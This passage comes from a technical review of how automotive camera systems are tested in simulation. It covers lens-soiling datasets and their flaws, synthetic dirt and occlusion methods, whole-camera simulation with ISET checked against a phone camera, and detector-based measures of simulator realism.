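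The first networks labelled tiles rather than individual pixels. Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues divided each picture into tiles of 64 by 64 pixels and marked a tile as soiled according to how much of it a polygon covered. Their network found about 99 per cent or more of the soiled tiles, depending on the camera, but between 29 and 41 per cent of the tiles it flagged were false alarms, which can waste washer water.

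In *TiledSoilingNet*, Das, Křížek and colleagues (2020) had the network estimate the share of each tile covered by each kind of soiling, because a tile often contains several kinds. They report that this is about ten times faster than having it classify every pixel.

Valeo, the car-parts supplier behind WoodScape, has made public 5,000 soiling images in which every pixel is assigned to one of four classes. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) reports that 39 per cent of the pixels are clear, 12 per cent transparent, 19 per cent semi-transparent and 30 per cent opaque. The masks look more exact than they are, because their outlines come from hand-drawn polygons and real soiling has a soft edge.

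### Soiled images without object labels

How much accuracy a detector loses to real dirt can be measured only on soiled images that also have boxes around the cars and pedestrians. WoodScape probably has none. Yogamani and colleagues list 5,000 frames with soiling labels separately from 10,000 with object boxes, and they say that some tasks are exceptions to their aim of labelling every image for every task. *Woodscape Fisheye Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Ramachandran, Sistu and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest on the 10,000 images with boxes. The winner reached a mAP of 0.51, but the results do not separate clean images from dirty ones. Dataset Ninja, a website that repackages public datasets, counts 15,000 images in its copy of WoodScape, the total expected if the two sets do not overlap. None of these sources explicitly rules out an overlap.

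Object labels alone would not be enough to measure how dirt affects a detector. Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Let's Get Dirty* that a fair measurement needs a clean version of the same image. Their own recordings don't provide one, because they put a random pattern of dirt on the lens, drive around for a while, and then start again with a new pattern. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one of these images, we can't tell whether it would have found the pedestrian through a clean lens. Uřičář and colleagues also note that real soiled images have no labels for what the dirt hides.

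WoodScape shows what soiling looks like and how well a network can find it, but it can't show how many objects a detector misses because of the soiling.

### The 2025 audit

Beránek and colleagues found that the official split of the 5,000 public images into 4,000 training and 1,000 test images is unsound. The images come in runs of seven or eight frames from the same scene and camera, and the split puts frames from the same run in both sets. A network can therefore score well on the test set by memorizing the same mud from training.

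They also found three problems with the labels. In 685 images the annotation is plainly wrong, for example cut off partway across the picture. In another 519 the boundary between transparent and semi-transparent is unclear. In about 1,375 the same scene is labelled transparent in one frame and semi-transparent in another. Removing all three groups leaves only about 32 per cent of the pixels for training and validation (calculated from their pixel counts).

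Their new split keeps each run together, with 4,503 images for training and 497 for testing. They trained nine standard networks that label every pixel and measured the share of test pixels each labelled correctly. Scores ranged from 91.2 to 94.0 per cent, with FPNet the highest. TiledSoilingNet had reached 87.4 per cent, but on Valeo's much larger private collection, so Beránek and colleagues call the comparison indirect.

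The new test set also looks easier than the training set. According to the published pixel counts, about 62 per cent of its pixels are clear, against 36 per cent in the training set. The two classes that are hardest to tell apart make up 15 per cent of the test pixels and 33 per cent of the training pixels. A network that labelled every pixel "clear" would score 62 per cent. The 497 images cover only about 66 scenes, at seven or eight frames per run, so the 2.8-point gap between the best and worst networks corresponds to about two scenes.

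Beránek and colleagues recommend training without the wrong and unclear images, because this shortened training and kept accuracy about the same. Accuracy fell for most networks only when they also left out the inconsistent images, probably because too few remained. But they cleaned only the training and validation images, so a network that learned better labels was still tested against the old ones.

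The audit means that any earlier score on the official public split is probably too high. The effect on Valeo's own figures is less certain. Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues split their 76,448 images to preserve class proportions, and they do not mention keeping frames from the same video together. At 30 frames a second, their sampled frames are a third of a second apart, so the same leak may have helped their network, but outsiders cannot check this without the private images.

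### Painting dirt with a neural network

Since real soiled images lack clean twins, Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues made dirty twins of clean ones. Their pipeline starts with CycleGAN, a network that learns to turn one kind of picture into another from two unpaired piles of examples, here clean and soiled images. It alters the whole picture, though, including the parts that should stay clean. A second network, trained on the WoodScape polygons, therefore finds the soiled regions in the generated picture. The pipeline softens this mask with a Gaussian filter and combines the two pictures:

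Î = (1 − m) × I + m × I_s

I is the clean picture, I_s is the generated soiled one, and m is the mask, which runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (fully soiled). The formula has the same two parts as that of Gu and colleagues, with 1 − m in place of a and the painted dirt in place of the scattered light. But the painted dirt does not change with the sunlight in the scene. If the network learned mud from overcast days, it will probably paint mud as it looks under cloud into a picture taken in low sunlight.

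A second version, DirtyGAN, gives the tester more control over the shape of the dirt. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them, to learn the shapes in the WoodScape annotations. Mixing the numbers for two existing patterns and rebuilding from the mixture gives a new pattern between them, and CycleGAN then generates dirt only inside that pattern. A sequence of such mixtures could animate moving dirt. Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues do not expect the first version to work well for water.

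They used the first version to make Dirty Cityscapes and Dirty WoodScape, which has 10,000 pairs of clean and soiled images. The clean images already had labels for every pixel, so they could test DeepLabV3+, a network that labels pixels, on both the clean and soiled images. The scores are mIoU in per cent.

| Dataset | Training images | Tested on clean | Tested on soiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoodScape | Clean | 56.6 | 34.8 |
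| WoodScape | Soiled | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| Cityscapes | Clean | 38.1 | 26.6 |
| Cityscapes | Soiled | 35.5 | 38.0 |

The network trained on clean pictures lost 38 per cent of its score on soiled WoodScape images and 30 per cent on soiled Cityscapes images. Some of this loss may reflect how much of the picture the dirt covers. Suppose a car fills 1,000 pixels and opaque mud hides 400 of them. If the score uses the original labels, a network that labels the visible part perfectly gets an IoU of 0.6. The description leaves unclear whether it does, since it treats soiled pixels as background in one place and has the network learn the hidden labels in another. The last row is also odd, because a soiled picture holds less information than its clean original and should not be easier to label. Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues do warn that training on soiled pictures is sensitive to overfitting.

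People without expertise could not tell real soiled images from generated ones, and experts only sometimes noticed a blurry texture or an unfamiliar pattern. However, a soiling detector trained on 8,000 generated images scored only 47.4 per cent on 2,000 real test images, compared with 74.0 per cent when trained on 8,000 real ones. The paper attributes the gap to a lack of variety in the generated dirt. Adding the generated images to the real ones raised the score to 91.7 per cent, while adding the same number of flipped or contrast-adjusted copies left it below 80 per cent. Generated dirt is therefore useful as extra training data, but that does not make it a good substitute for real dirt in a test.

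### Pasting WoodScape masks into other pictures

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Occluded nuScenes*, took real dirt shapes instead of generating them. Their starting point is nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded with six cameras, radar and lidar. They turned WoodScape's soiling patterns into masks, with 1 for soiled pixels and 0 for clean ones, softened the edges, and blurred the picture inside:

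I' = I × (1 − M) + G ∗ (I × M)

M is the softened mask and G is a Gaussian filter between 15 and 251 pixels wide. The soiled area shows a blurred version of the scene, with no loss of light and no scattered light. This is roughly how condensation looks, and Kumar and colleagues describe it as a subtle haze. Mud looks quite different. About half of the soiled pixels in WoodScape are opaque, and there the simulation shows a blurred scene where the real camera recorded nothing. The simulation also misrepresents thin dust, which lowers contrast but keeps edges, because the filter removes edges.

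Softening the mask prevents a sharp false line around the dirt. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) gives the same formula with a hard mask of zeros and ones. On an evenly grey picture, this makes pixels just outside a straight mask edge 50 per cent too bright and those just inside 50 per cent too dark. A detector could respond strongly to the resulting line, which a real dirty lens does not produce. Softening the mask with the same filter reduces the error to at most about 8 per cent (both figures calculated from the formulas).

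The shapes come from fisheye cameras. On the narrower cameras of nuScenes, the same mud would leave a larger, softer and fainter mark. Any masks from the images with cut-off annotations may also have the wrong outline.

Occluded nuScenes has three other kinds of obstruction. The dirt filter adds patches to the pixel values, more strongly in bright areas. The water filter smears the picture in one direction and lays droplet shapes over it. The scratch filter blends in pictures of scratches. Kumar and colleagues measured how much each one lowered SSIM, the measure of structural similarity, where 0 would mean no change:

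| Obstruction | Mild | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Water | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Scratches (mixed strengths) | – | 0.34 | – |
| WoodScape masks (mixed filter sizes) | – | 0.074 | – |

The strongest dirt changed the pictures about twelve times as much as the WoodScape masks did, so it matters a great deal which obstruction caused a reported loss, but Kumar and colleagues do not specify it. They give one clean and one occluded score for each of three systems that map the car's surroundings as seen from above. SimpleBEV's IoU for vehicles fell from 47.4 to 34.3 per cent, BEVCar's mIoU for map elements from 70.9 to 60.1, and BEVFusion's mAP for objects from 56.6 to 48.6. BEVCar also uses radar and BEVFusion also uses lidar, which may explain their smaller losses, but it is unclear from the description whether those sensors were working normally. Kumar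 and colleagues acknowledge that the obstructions only approximate real ones.

### Drops that move

Tests on single images cannot show how water and mud on the lens differ over time. A drop may slide away and reveal a pedestrian it hid in the previous frame, but dried mud hides the same part of the view until someone cleans the lens.

*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) simulates rain and snow on the lens as particles, each with its own position, size and speed. The particles stick to the glass and drift downwards and sideways from frame to frame. The tool changes camera images from three driving simulators, including CARLA, at 30 frames a second before they reach the driving system, so the system's mistake in one frame can affect where the car is in the next. The tester can also place the drops on the parts of the picture that the network relies on most. This is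 a useful worst-case test but a poor guide to how the system performs in ordinary rain.

The five strengths range from 20 to 100 per cent opacity. At the top level, a drop of water hides everything behind it, like mud. At the lower levels, the drop is a tinted overlay, so it doesn't bend the scene as real water does. Leonhard and colleagues ran 2,450 simulated drives to rank 49 image changes by how much they disturbed a lane-keeping network. Their paper gives no score for the lens effects, so how much these affect perception is unknown.

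The soiling filter of Hefny and colleagues is closer to the physics in that it draws 15 to 150 dark spots with soft edges, although the spots stay in place and scatter no light. Where two spots overlap, the filter uses only the darker one, to keep the picture from turning black. In the equation of Gu and colleagues, the losses add up because the two specks block different parts of the beam. If each speck removes 30 per cent of the light, the overlap should keep 40 per cent, but the filter keeps 70.

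All these simulators work on finished pictures, so a mark that halves a pixel value represents dirt that removes about 78 per cent of the light (at a gamma of 2.2). They also leave the camera's exposure unchanged. With a real camera, if mud blacks out half of the frame, the average brightness halves, and a simple auto-exposure controller doubles the exposure and may overexpose the clean half. The detector could then miss a pedestrian in that half. A composited picture doesn't reproduce this effect because its clean half keeps its original brightness.

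### The same scene, clean and soiled

Real pairs of clean and soiled images exist mainly for water. In 2019, Porav, Bruls and Newman built a set-up that recorded the same scene with and without water drops on the lens, and used the pairs to train a network that removes the drops. Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues object that water dripping slowly onto a lens does not resemble rain, which hits it hard and splashes. Li and Cao (2025), in *Seeing through Unclear Glass*, write that few researchers have used real pairs and that those few considered only raindrops. Their own work also covers mud and dirt, but it aims to restore the image. Neither their project nor the 2019 one was designed to count the objects a detector misses because of a wet or dirty lens.

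Gu and colleagues' method could supply the missing test material for thin dirt. A tester could get the maps a and b for a dirty lens by photographing a checkerboard through it twice, with the black and white squares swapped in the second picture. The tester could then apply the maps to any clean, labelled RAW image from the same camera and vary c to imitate lighting from cloud to low sun. Gu and colleagues found that a picture's average brightness predicts c poorly, because much of the scattered light comes from outside the frame.

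A parked car with a lens washer could provide the real comparison by photographing the same street before and after a wash. Any stationary object that the detector finds only in the second picture may have been missed in the first because of dirt. A third picture, taken straight after the second, would show how often detections change by chance. The test works for parked cars and signs but not for moving pedestrians, and it covers only dirt that the washer removes.

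## Simulating a whole camera and checking it against a physical one

The Image System Engineering Toolbox (ISET), developed at Stanford University, starts from the light in a virtual scene, while most simulators of lens dirt alter finished pictures. ISET is free and open-source, and its developers have compared it with a physical phone camera one property at a time.

### The four stages and what they need

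| Stage | What the program calculates | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | The light leaving every surface, wavelength by wavelength | 3D shapes, the reflectance of each material, the spectrum of each light source |
| Lens | The light reaching each point of the sensor | The lens design, or a substitute fitted to it |
| Sensor | Electrons, voltages and digital values | Pixel size, colour filters, capacity, gain and noise figures |
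| ISP | The finished picture | The manufacturer's algorithms and settings |

The scene stage stores a full spectrum because red, green and blue values are not enough to simulate a different sensor. The signal in a colour channel c is

signal_c = Σ light(λ) × sensitivity_c(λ)

summed over all wavelengths λ. Suppose one surface sends 10 units of light at 550 nanometres and another sends 20 units at 600. A green channel with sensitivities of 0.6 and 0.3 at those wavelengths records 6 for both. A second camera, with sensitivities of 0.6 and 0.4, records 6 and 8. The first camera's picture no longer contains the difference that the second would have seen.

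The lens stage traces rays through the glass, which normally requires the shape and position of every lens element. Phone makers keep these secret. *Accurate smartphone camera simulation using 3D scenes* (Lyu, Goossens and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a "black-box" file from the vendor of the Google Pixel 4a, which lets lens-design software calculate where each ray comes out without revealing the design. The team computed 128,561 pairs of entering and leaving rays and fitted four polynomials to them. Four numbers describe each ray (two for position and two for direction), and the polynomials convert the entering numbers into the leaving ones.

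The manufacturer supplied the pixel size (1.4 micrometres), capacity (6,000 electrons) and gain of the phone's Sony sensor. Lyu and colleagues measured the noise figures under even light. The phone's ISP software is proprietary, so they did not simulate it and compared nearly unprocessed sensor values instead.

Simulating one 12-megapixel image with 3,072 rays per pixel took 15 hours on a 40-core processor. Lyu and colleagues expected a graphics card to cut this to about 1.5 hours, but 1,000 images would still take about two months. Testers can save much of this work by reusing results. Liu and colleagues render each ISETHDR driving scene four times, once each for the sky, headlamps, streetlights and other lights. Because light from separate sources adds up, they can mix the four versions in any proportion and turn day into night without tracing new rays. They can also feed the same scene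 to many simulated sensors.

### The comparison with a Pixel 4a

The physical test scene was a Cornell box, a standard test object in computer graphics. The box is wooden, with a red left wall, a green right wall, and white walls elsewhere. A lamp shines in through the top, two blocks cast shadows, and the coloured walls tint the light that reaches the blocks. Lyu and colleagues measured the spectrum of the lamp and the reflectance of the paper on the walls, modelled the box on a computer, and compared real and simulated images.

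To test sharpness, they placed slanted edges 0.3 and 0.5 metres from the camera and focused on each in turn. The simulated blur matched the measured blur to within a few per cent for both the focused and unfocused edges. Both edges appeared within 0.8 mm of the image centre, on a sensor whose corners are 3.5 mm from the centre, so the test does not cover the corners, where most lenses are least sharp.

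The simulated noise also matched the real noise well. In 500 small, evenly lit patches, the standard deviation of the green pixels rose with brightness in the same way in real and simulated images. However, the selection rule excluded any patch with a pixel more than three standard deviations from the average. This would exclude patches containing the isolated specks of long-tailed read noise. That noise made the most difference in denoising tests at very low light, so the match does not show that the simulated noise is right in near darkness.

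Colours simulated from the sensor's published sensitivities differed substantially from the measured ones. Lyu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to differences in gain and to signal leaking between neighbouring pixels. They fitted a correction to photographs of a 24-colour chart under three lights, which brought the simulated values to within 8.9 per cent of the measured ones. In a further check with 24 colours, three lights and eight camera positions, the corrected values were close to the real ones but scattered more than noise alone would explain.

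The simulation also reproduced light bouncing between surfaces. On the grey patches of a chart inside the box, the green-to-red ratio rose from 1.08 near the red wall to 1.28 near the green wall. The simulated values followed this change after one overall adjustment for a slight tilt of the real chart.

The clearest failure was in relative illumination, the brightness at the edge of the image compared with the centre. At 3 mm from the centre, the lens model predicted a fall of about 60 per cent, but the real camera lost about 70 per cent, so a simulated pixel there would collect about a third more light than a real one. Lyu and colleagues think the cause is the layer of tiny lenses on top of the sensor, for which they had no data, and they used the measured curve in the rest of the work. That is reasonable for a camera that already exists, but no measured curve is available for one that has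 not been built.

The comparison shows that ISET can predict a particular sensor's output in a small, well-measured scene, which is a good reason to trust how it models light. None of these checks involved a detector, so they do not yet test its effect on perception.

Liu and colleagues later compared simulated night roads with real ones by eye, using a model of the same phone. In both sets of pictures, a rider becomes easier to see as exposure rises from 5 to 40 milliseconds, until glare from headlamps behind covers much of the rider. The real and simulated pictures show different scenes, so matching detections could not be counted.

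### Moving a car detector between cameras

In *Neural Network Generalization*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019) trained Mask R-CNN to find cars using 3,000 images from one source and tested it on images from another. Three sources were real driving datasets and three were simulated. ISETAuto, their own ray-traced set, combined city scenes with the specifications of an ON Semiconductor automotive sensor. Synscapes is also ray-traced, and SYNTHIA comes from a game engine. The scores are AP at an IoU of 0.5, and repeated training runs differed by less than about 0.01.

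| Tested on | Trained on KITTI | BDD100K | Cityscapes | ISETAuto | Synscapes | SYNTHIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| BDD100K | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Cityscapes | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

A detector trained on ISETAuto images did almost as well on KITTI as one trained on real images from another dataset. On BDD100K it did slightly better than a detector trained on Cityscapes. Liu and colleagues conclude that moving from simulated to real images reduces performance about as much as moving from one real camera to another.

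The datasets differ in much more than their cameras, though. KITTI's labels leave out cars less than 25 pixels tall, which partly explains why detectors trained on it do so badly on other datasets. The streets and traffic also differ, so ISETAuto's advantage over Synscapes could come from its scenes rather than its camera model.

Simulation removes this problem because one part of the camera can change while the scenes stay the same. The next table gives the scores of two detectors tested on the same version of the camera, one trained on a different version and the other trained on that version. The images are RAW in every row except the exposure rows, where either kind of image may apply.

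| Part changed | Trained on | Tested on | Score | Score if trained on the test version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour filters | Monochrome | Bayer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Bit depth, monochrome | 8 bits | 10 bits | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Bit depth, monochrome | 10 bits | 8 bits | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Bit depth, Bayer | 10 bits | 16 bits | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Exposure control | Centre of the image | Whole image | 0.71 | 0.71 |
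| Exposure control | Whole image | Centre of the image | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Changing the colour filters made almost no difference for cars, although it might for traffic lights. Changing the bit depth lowered the detector's score by 7 to 16 points, even with the same streets and lens. When the exposure was set from the whole image, the detector scored about 0.71 whichever images it had trained on, so the loss comes from the test images themselves. A bright sky shortens the exposure and leaves the cars too dark.

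Detectors trained on images from large pixels performed well on images from smaller ones, but detectors trained on small-pixel images did poorly on large-pixel images, which show less detail. Demosaicing raised the score of a detector trained and tested on 8-bit Bayer images from 0.38 to 0.80, but made no significant difference at 10 bits. Detectors also transferred poorly between images whose gamma exponents differed by more than 0.1, for example 0.1 and 0.3.

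These results make the missing ISP in the Pixel comparison more important. A tester who simulates the lens and sensor accurately but guesses the tone curve could see a drop in detection that the real camera would not cause.

Retraining the detector for every camera hides such effects. Liu, Lian and colleagues did this for daytime scenes in *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection*, and detectors trained on RAW images found cars about as well as those trained on processed ones. Processing thus harms a detector mainly when it changes after training, as happens when a finished product is tested on simulated images.

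The same work compared exposure times by the distance at which AP falls to 0.5. In a bright scene, the best of three exposure times gave about 140 metres and the other two gave 125 and 100. In a dim scene, the best gave about 130 metres and the others 35 or less. Average scores can hide rare failures. In one example, a shiny white car in the middle of the frame made the simulated camera use a short exposure, and the detector missed a red car in the shadow of a building. Merging three exposures made the red car detectable, but such cases were too rare to change the average score.

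### Thirteen simulated cameras by day and by night

Liu, Shah and colleagues (*Using Simulation to Quantify the Performance of Automotive Perception Systems*, 2023) placed a single car on a rural road at six distances from 25 to 200 metres, in 300 scenes. They simulated 13 cameras based on the Pixel's Sony sensor, with different pixel sizes and f-numbers, and ran a COCO-trained YOLOv5 detector without retraining it.

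MTF50 is given here in cycles per millimetre on the sensor. Multiplying by the pixel size gives cycles per pixel, so 100 cycles per millimetre equals 0.14 cycles per pixel for a 1.4-micrometre pixel. By day, raising MTF50 from 75 to 125 cycles per millimetre extended the distance at which AP reached 0.5 by about 20 metres. Cameras with equal MTF50 still differed in this distance by up to three standard deviations, or about 30 metres, so MTF50 is a useful but incomplete guide to detection distance.

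Darkness mattered far more. At 0.1 to 1 lux, every camera did much worse than by day, and sharpness gave less of an advantage. In a separate test with one camera, extra light stopped helping above about 10 lux. Some pictures of cars at 150 metres were overexposed because the simulated exposure control set the exposure poorly.

The 13 cameras have no physical counterparts, so the distances are predictions. They are probably too optimistic for night driving, because the simulation leaves out lens aberrations and motion blur, even though exposures can last up to 16 milliseconds.

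### Three physical cameras in TaCOS

*TaCOS* (Yan and Dansereau, 2024), a method for choosing a camera by testing candidates in a virtual world, compares simulated and physical cameras more directly. It renders scenes with the Unreal Engine and adds calibrated noise to the images. For one camera, a FLIR Flea3, Yan and Dansereau photographed a chart of grey bars and recreated the chart in the simulator. The variance of the simulated pixel values matched that of the real ones well at each brightness.

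Yan and Dansereau then compared three cameras used in robotics, the FLIR, a Luxonis OAK-D and a Basler Dart. Each photographed a textured target from ten positions. They tested feature matching, in which software finds distinctive points in one picture and looks for the same points in the next, but not object detection. The cameras ranked in the same order in simulation as in reality, but the simulated pictures produced more correct matches. They attributed this difference to flaws in the printed target.

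Three cameras can be ranked in only six orders, so a random guess would be right one time in six. The result is also weak evidence about object detection. In the simulated rooms that Yan and Dansereau used for camera design, the Basler matched the most points by day (131, against 115 for the OAK-D and 77 for the FLIR) but had the lowest detection score, 0.23 against 0.37 for the other two. Nobody checked those detection scores against the physical cameras.

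### Checks on single components

NVIDIA reports a narrower check of its own DRIVE Sim simulator. Engineers photographed calibration charts with 12 car cameras, recreated the laboratory in the simulator, and ran the same calibration software on both sets of images. The estimated camera positions agreed to within 3 cm. The positions of the chart corners differed between real and simulated images by an average of 1.4 pixels, or 1.62 pixels with the faster real-time renderer. NVIDIA's limit for real calibrations is 2 pixels.

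An offset of 1.4 pixels is negligible for a nearby car, but a sideways shift of that size lowers the IoU of a 10-pixel-wide box around a distant pedestrian to 0.75, which fails the strictest thresholds in mAP@0.5:0.95.

NVIDIA also compared the simulated colours of a 24-patch chart with the real ones and found them close. It first scaled every patch relative to a white one, so the comparison would not reveal an error in overall brightness or white balance. The post covers only calibration and colour, and NVIDIA leaves the effect of colour errors on neural networks for later tests.

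Chen, Batagoda and Negrut (2025), in *DiffPhysCam*, checked more components of a FLIR industrial camera. To measure motion blur, they photographed a spinning black-and-white disc at three speeds and six exposure times. The simulated blur was within 8 per cent of the real blur in all 18 cases. Defocus blur was less accurate, with an average error of 18 per cent for the better of two blur shapes and errors of up to 58 per cent at some distances. The noise calibration failed because measurements at different camera settings did not lie on one line, as the theory predicts they should. Chen and colleagues instead used a single setting and adjusted the noise by eye.

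Even the good results are less independent than they look, because Chen and colleagues tuned the simulator on the same photographs they used to score it. They also say that ISET takes more than an hour per image, which is too slow for simulating a moving robot.

### What physical parameters make possible

The best argument for simulating a whole camera is that every setting refers to something an engineer can measure or buy, so each test condition describes a particular camera and light level. Liu and colleagues estimate that a pixel 1 to 3 micrometres wide, behind an f/4 lens, collects only a few dozen photons in 16 milliseconds from the darker parts of a night road. If it collects 30 electrons, then with the Pixel's sensor parameters (a read noise of about 3 electrons, calculated from the published voltages), the signal-to-noise ratio is about 4.8, and the pixel's value is only 5 steps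 above black at the lowest gain. A pixel twice as wide would collect 120 electrons and reach a ratio of about 10.6.

Simulation can also compare parts before anyone builds them into a car. Liu and colleagues simulated a sensor with a large and a small light-sensitive area in each pixel. The small area still records detail where the large one clips. Over the whole ISETHDR dataset, adding the small area left AP for cars at 0.39 and raised AP for people from 0.224 to 0.244. In a tunnel scene, however, it kept both the dark interior and the bright exit visible. Testers can therefore use simulation to look for conditions in which a more expensive sensor would help.

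A model's parameters have less physical meaning when the model needs correction factors. Chen and colleagues had to multiply the exposure time by 1.283 to match the real motion blur, so a tester who enters 10 milliseconds gets the blur of a 12.8-millisecond exposure. The correction may not hold for another lens or kind of movement.

Most of the evidence on simulating whole cameras dates from 2019 to 2024 and comes from charts, boxes and other small indoor scenes. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review, distinguishes using real measurements to build a simulator from testing whether its results carry over to reality. The camera studies have made more progress on the first than on the second.

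Some recent work on driving does test the second, but for other outputs or other sensors. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) reconstructs recorded drives and measures how far a simulated car drifts from the real car's path over 50 clips. Adding simulated sensors changed the drift only slightly, but a car can follow the right path even if its detector misses a parked van. In *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025), adding even small amounts of real data to the simulated training data markedly improved detectors for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. The gap between simulated and real data was large there, but this isn't direct evidence about ordinary cameras.

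*VisionSIM* (2026) compares simulated and real captures for several unusual sensors. For a sensor that measures distance from the phase of reflected light, the average phase error on a stop sign was 0.13 radians, about 2 per cent of the full range. For a sensor that detects single photons, the simulated detection figure was 0.221 and the measured figure was 0.229. *VisionSIM* attributes this difference to the simulation's input, which was ordinary video from a camera whose white balance and tone response were unknown. A simulation that starts from a model of the physical scene avoids that error.

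## Measuring which parts of a camera model a detector responds to

The component checks on *VisionSIM*, DRIVE Sim and similar simulators compare measured quantities such as blur width or corner position. Errors in some of these quantities may not affect a detector's results, while errors in others may change them a lot. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, therefore measure realism by a detector's results. If the detector does equally well on real and simulated images with similar content, they count the simulation as realistic for that detector, even if the pixels differ.

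### Comparing batches of similar objects

The method does not need an exact replica of a real scene, whereas the comparison of ISET with a phone camera did. The test objects were small red and green cones that mark out a course for a one-sixth-scale self-driving car.

Each labelled cone's score is the IoU between its labelled box and the detector's box. The program takes one real cone, cuts out a patch of 120 by 120 pixels around it, and searches both datasets for patches with labelled boxes in nearly the same places. Two patches match if the IoU of their labelled areas is at least 0.8. The search uses only the labels, so lighting and texture don't affect which patches match. This gives a batch of similar real cones and a batch of similar simulated ones. The program measures the distance between the two batches' scores, repeats this for every real cone that has a simulated match, and averages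 the distances.

The distance is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift that turns one set of scores into the other. For two batches of the same size, it is enough to sort both, pair them off and average the gaps. Suppose a detector draws good boxes around two real cones and misses a third, and two simulators each provide three matching cones:

| Images | Scores, sorted | Mean score | Distance from real |
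|---|---|---|---|
| Real camera | 0, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.60 | – |
| Simulator A | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Simulator B | 0.1, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.10 |

The gaps for simulator A are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, averaging 0.4, while those for simulator B are all 0.1. Comparing means would favour A, even though the detector finds all three of A's cones and misses a real one.

Sorting also discards which cone got which score. If the detector misses the left-hand cone in the real image and the right-hand one in the simulated image, the distance is zero. Matching limits this problem, since the cones in a batch have similar sizes and surroundings, but does not remove it. The measure also starts from labelled cones, so it does not count boxes the detector draws where there is no cone.

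Elmquist and colleagues split their real laboratory images into three sets, and did the same with the simulated ones, to find out how large a distance to expect without any simulation gap. With a detector trained on simulated images, the distance between real and simulated sets was much larger than the distance between two simulated sets. With a detector trained on real images, all the distances were small. The simulator was therefore a good substitute for reality when testing the second detector, but not the first.

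Only about half of the cones in each set had a match in the other, so the comparison left out the rest. In a second test, in a hallway, the unmatched cones tended to be in the more complicated views, which testers often care about most.

Elmquist and colleagues also moved the simulated camera by about 1 cm and 1 degree and compared the images from before and after. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores was smaller than the difference found by comparing scores cone by cone. They count this as an advantage of the Wasserstein distance, since such a small movement should not matter. The smaller value partly follows from the math, because the Wasserstein distance pairs sorted scores, which gives the smallest average gap of any pairing.

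### Cones in a laboratory

In *Camera simulation for robot simulation*, Elmquist and colleagues used this distance to test the parts of a camera model. They built a virtual copy of the laboratory, simulated the car's wide-angle USB camera, and then changed one thing at a time.

| Component | Starting version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 20 ceiling lights | One light |
| Floor | Reflects the cones | No reflections |
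| Rays per pixel | 4 | 1 |
| Lens distortion | Calibrated, accurate to within 1% | Simpler one-parameter model, or none (pinhole) |
| Noise | None | Gaussian, standard deviation 0.01 |
| Demosaicing | None | Bayer sampling and interpolation |
| Exposure | As rendered | Brightness matched to real images |
| White balance | Tinted like the real camera | Correct |

In the first experiment, they trained the small detector YOLOv5 Nano on real images and compared its scores on real images with its scores on each version of the simulation. This corresponds to testing a finished detector in simulation. The pinhole version was by far the least realistic. The versions with the simpler lens model and the single light were slightly closer to reality than the starting version, and the other changes made little difference.

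In the second experiment, Elmquist and colleagues trained a new detector on each version and compared its scores on that version with its scores on real images. The correctly white-balanced version had by far the largest difference. For the other versions, the difference was between 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they consider too large to trust a detector trained in simulation. They trained one detector per version, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

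A pinhole camera has no lens distortion. It keeps straight lines straight, but it stretches objects towards the edges. An object at an angle θ from the centre of the view looks 1/cos θ times as wide, relative to its height, as it would in the middle. Elmquist and colleagues estimated the horizontal view of the camera in their first study at 80 degrees. At the edge of such a view, θ is 40 degrees and a cone looks 1.3 times too wide. A detector that drew a box of the normal width around it would get an IoU of only 0.77. A real wide-angle lens squeezes the edges instead. The usual model moves each point from its distance r to a new distance

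r′ = r × (1 + k₁r² + k₂r⁴ + …)

from the image centre, and engineers find the values of k by photographing a checkerboard.

The tint in the real camera's images explains the surprising white balance result. Elmquist and colleagues measured this tint with the grey-world method, which assumes that the average colour of a scene is grey, and applied it to the simulated images. Suppose the real images average 90 in red, 110 in green and 130 in blue. A simulated white wall with the value 200 in each channel then becomes 164, 200 and 236. A faithful camera model has to include the camera's faults, but the "correct" version left out the tint and so simulated a better camera than the one on the car.

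### Streets from a video game

Elmquist and colleagues repeated the experiment with city streets, where nobody could build a virtual copy. They used Cityscapes as the real data and GTAV, a set of labelled images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, as the simulation. They replaced the detector with a network that labels every pixel. The game's images were already rendered, so they could only alter the finished images and did not test lighting, reflections or rays per pixel. They also left out demosaicing because they had shrunk the images.

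With a network trained on Cityscapes, shifting GTAV's colours to the white balance of Cityscapes brought the results closest to reality. Matching the brightness as well brought no further improvement. Noise and lens distortion both made the simulation less realistic, but the distortion came from the laboratory's wide-angle camera, which was not used to record Cityscapes. The journal version, *Synthetic image generation for robot simulation* (Elmquist, Serban and Negrut, 2023), explicitly distinguishes changes modelled on the real camera, which test realism, from other changes, which only test how sensitive the network is.

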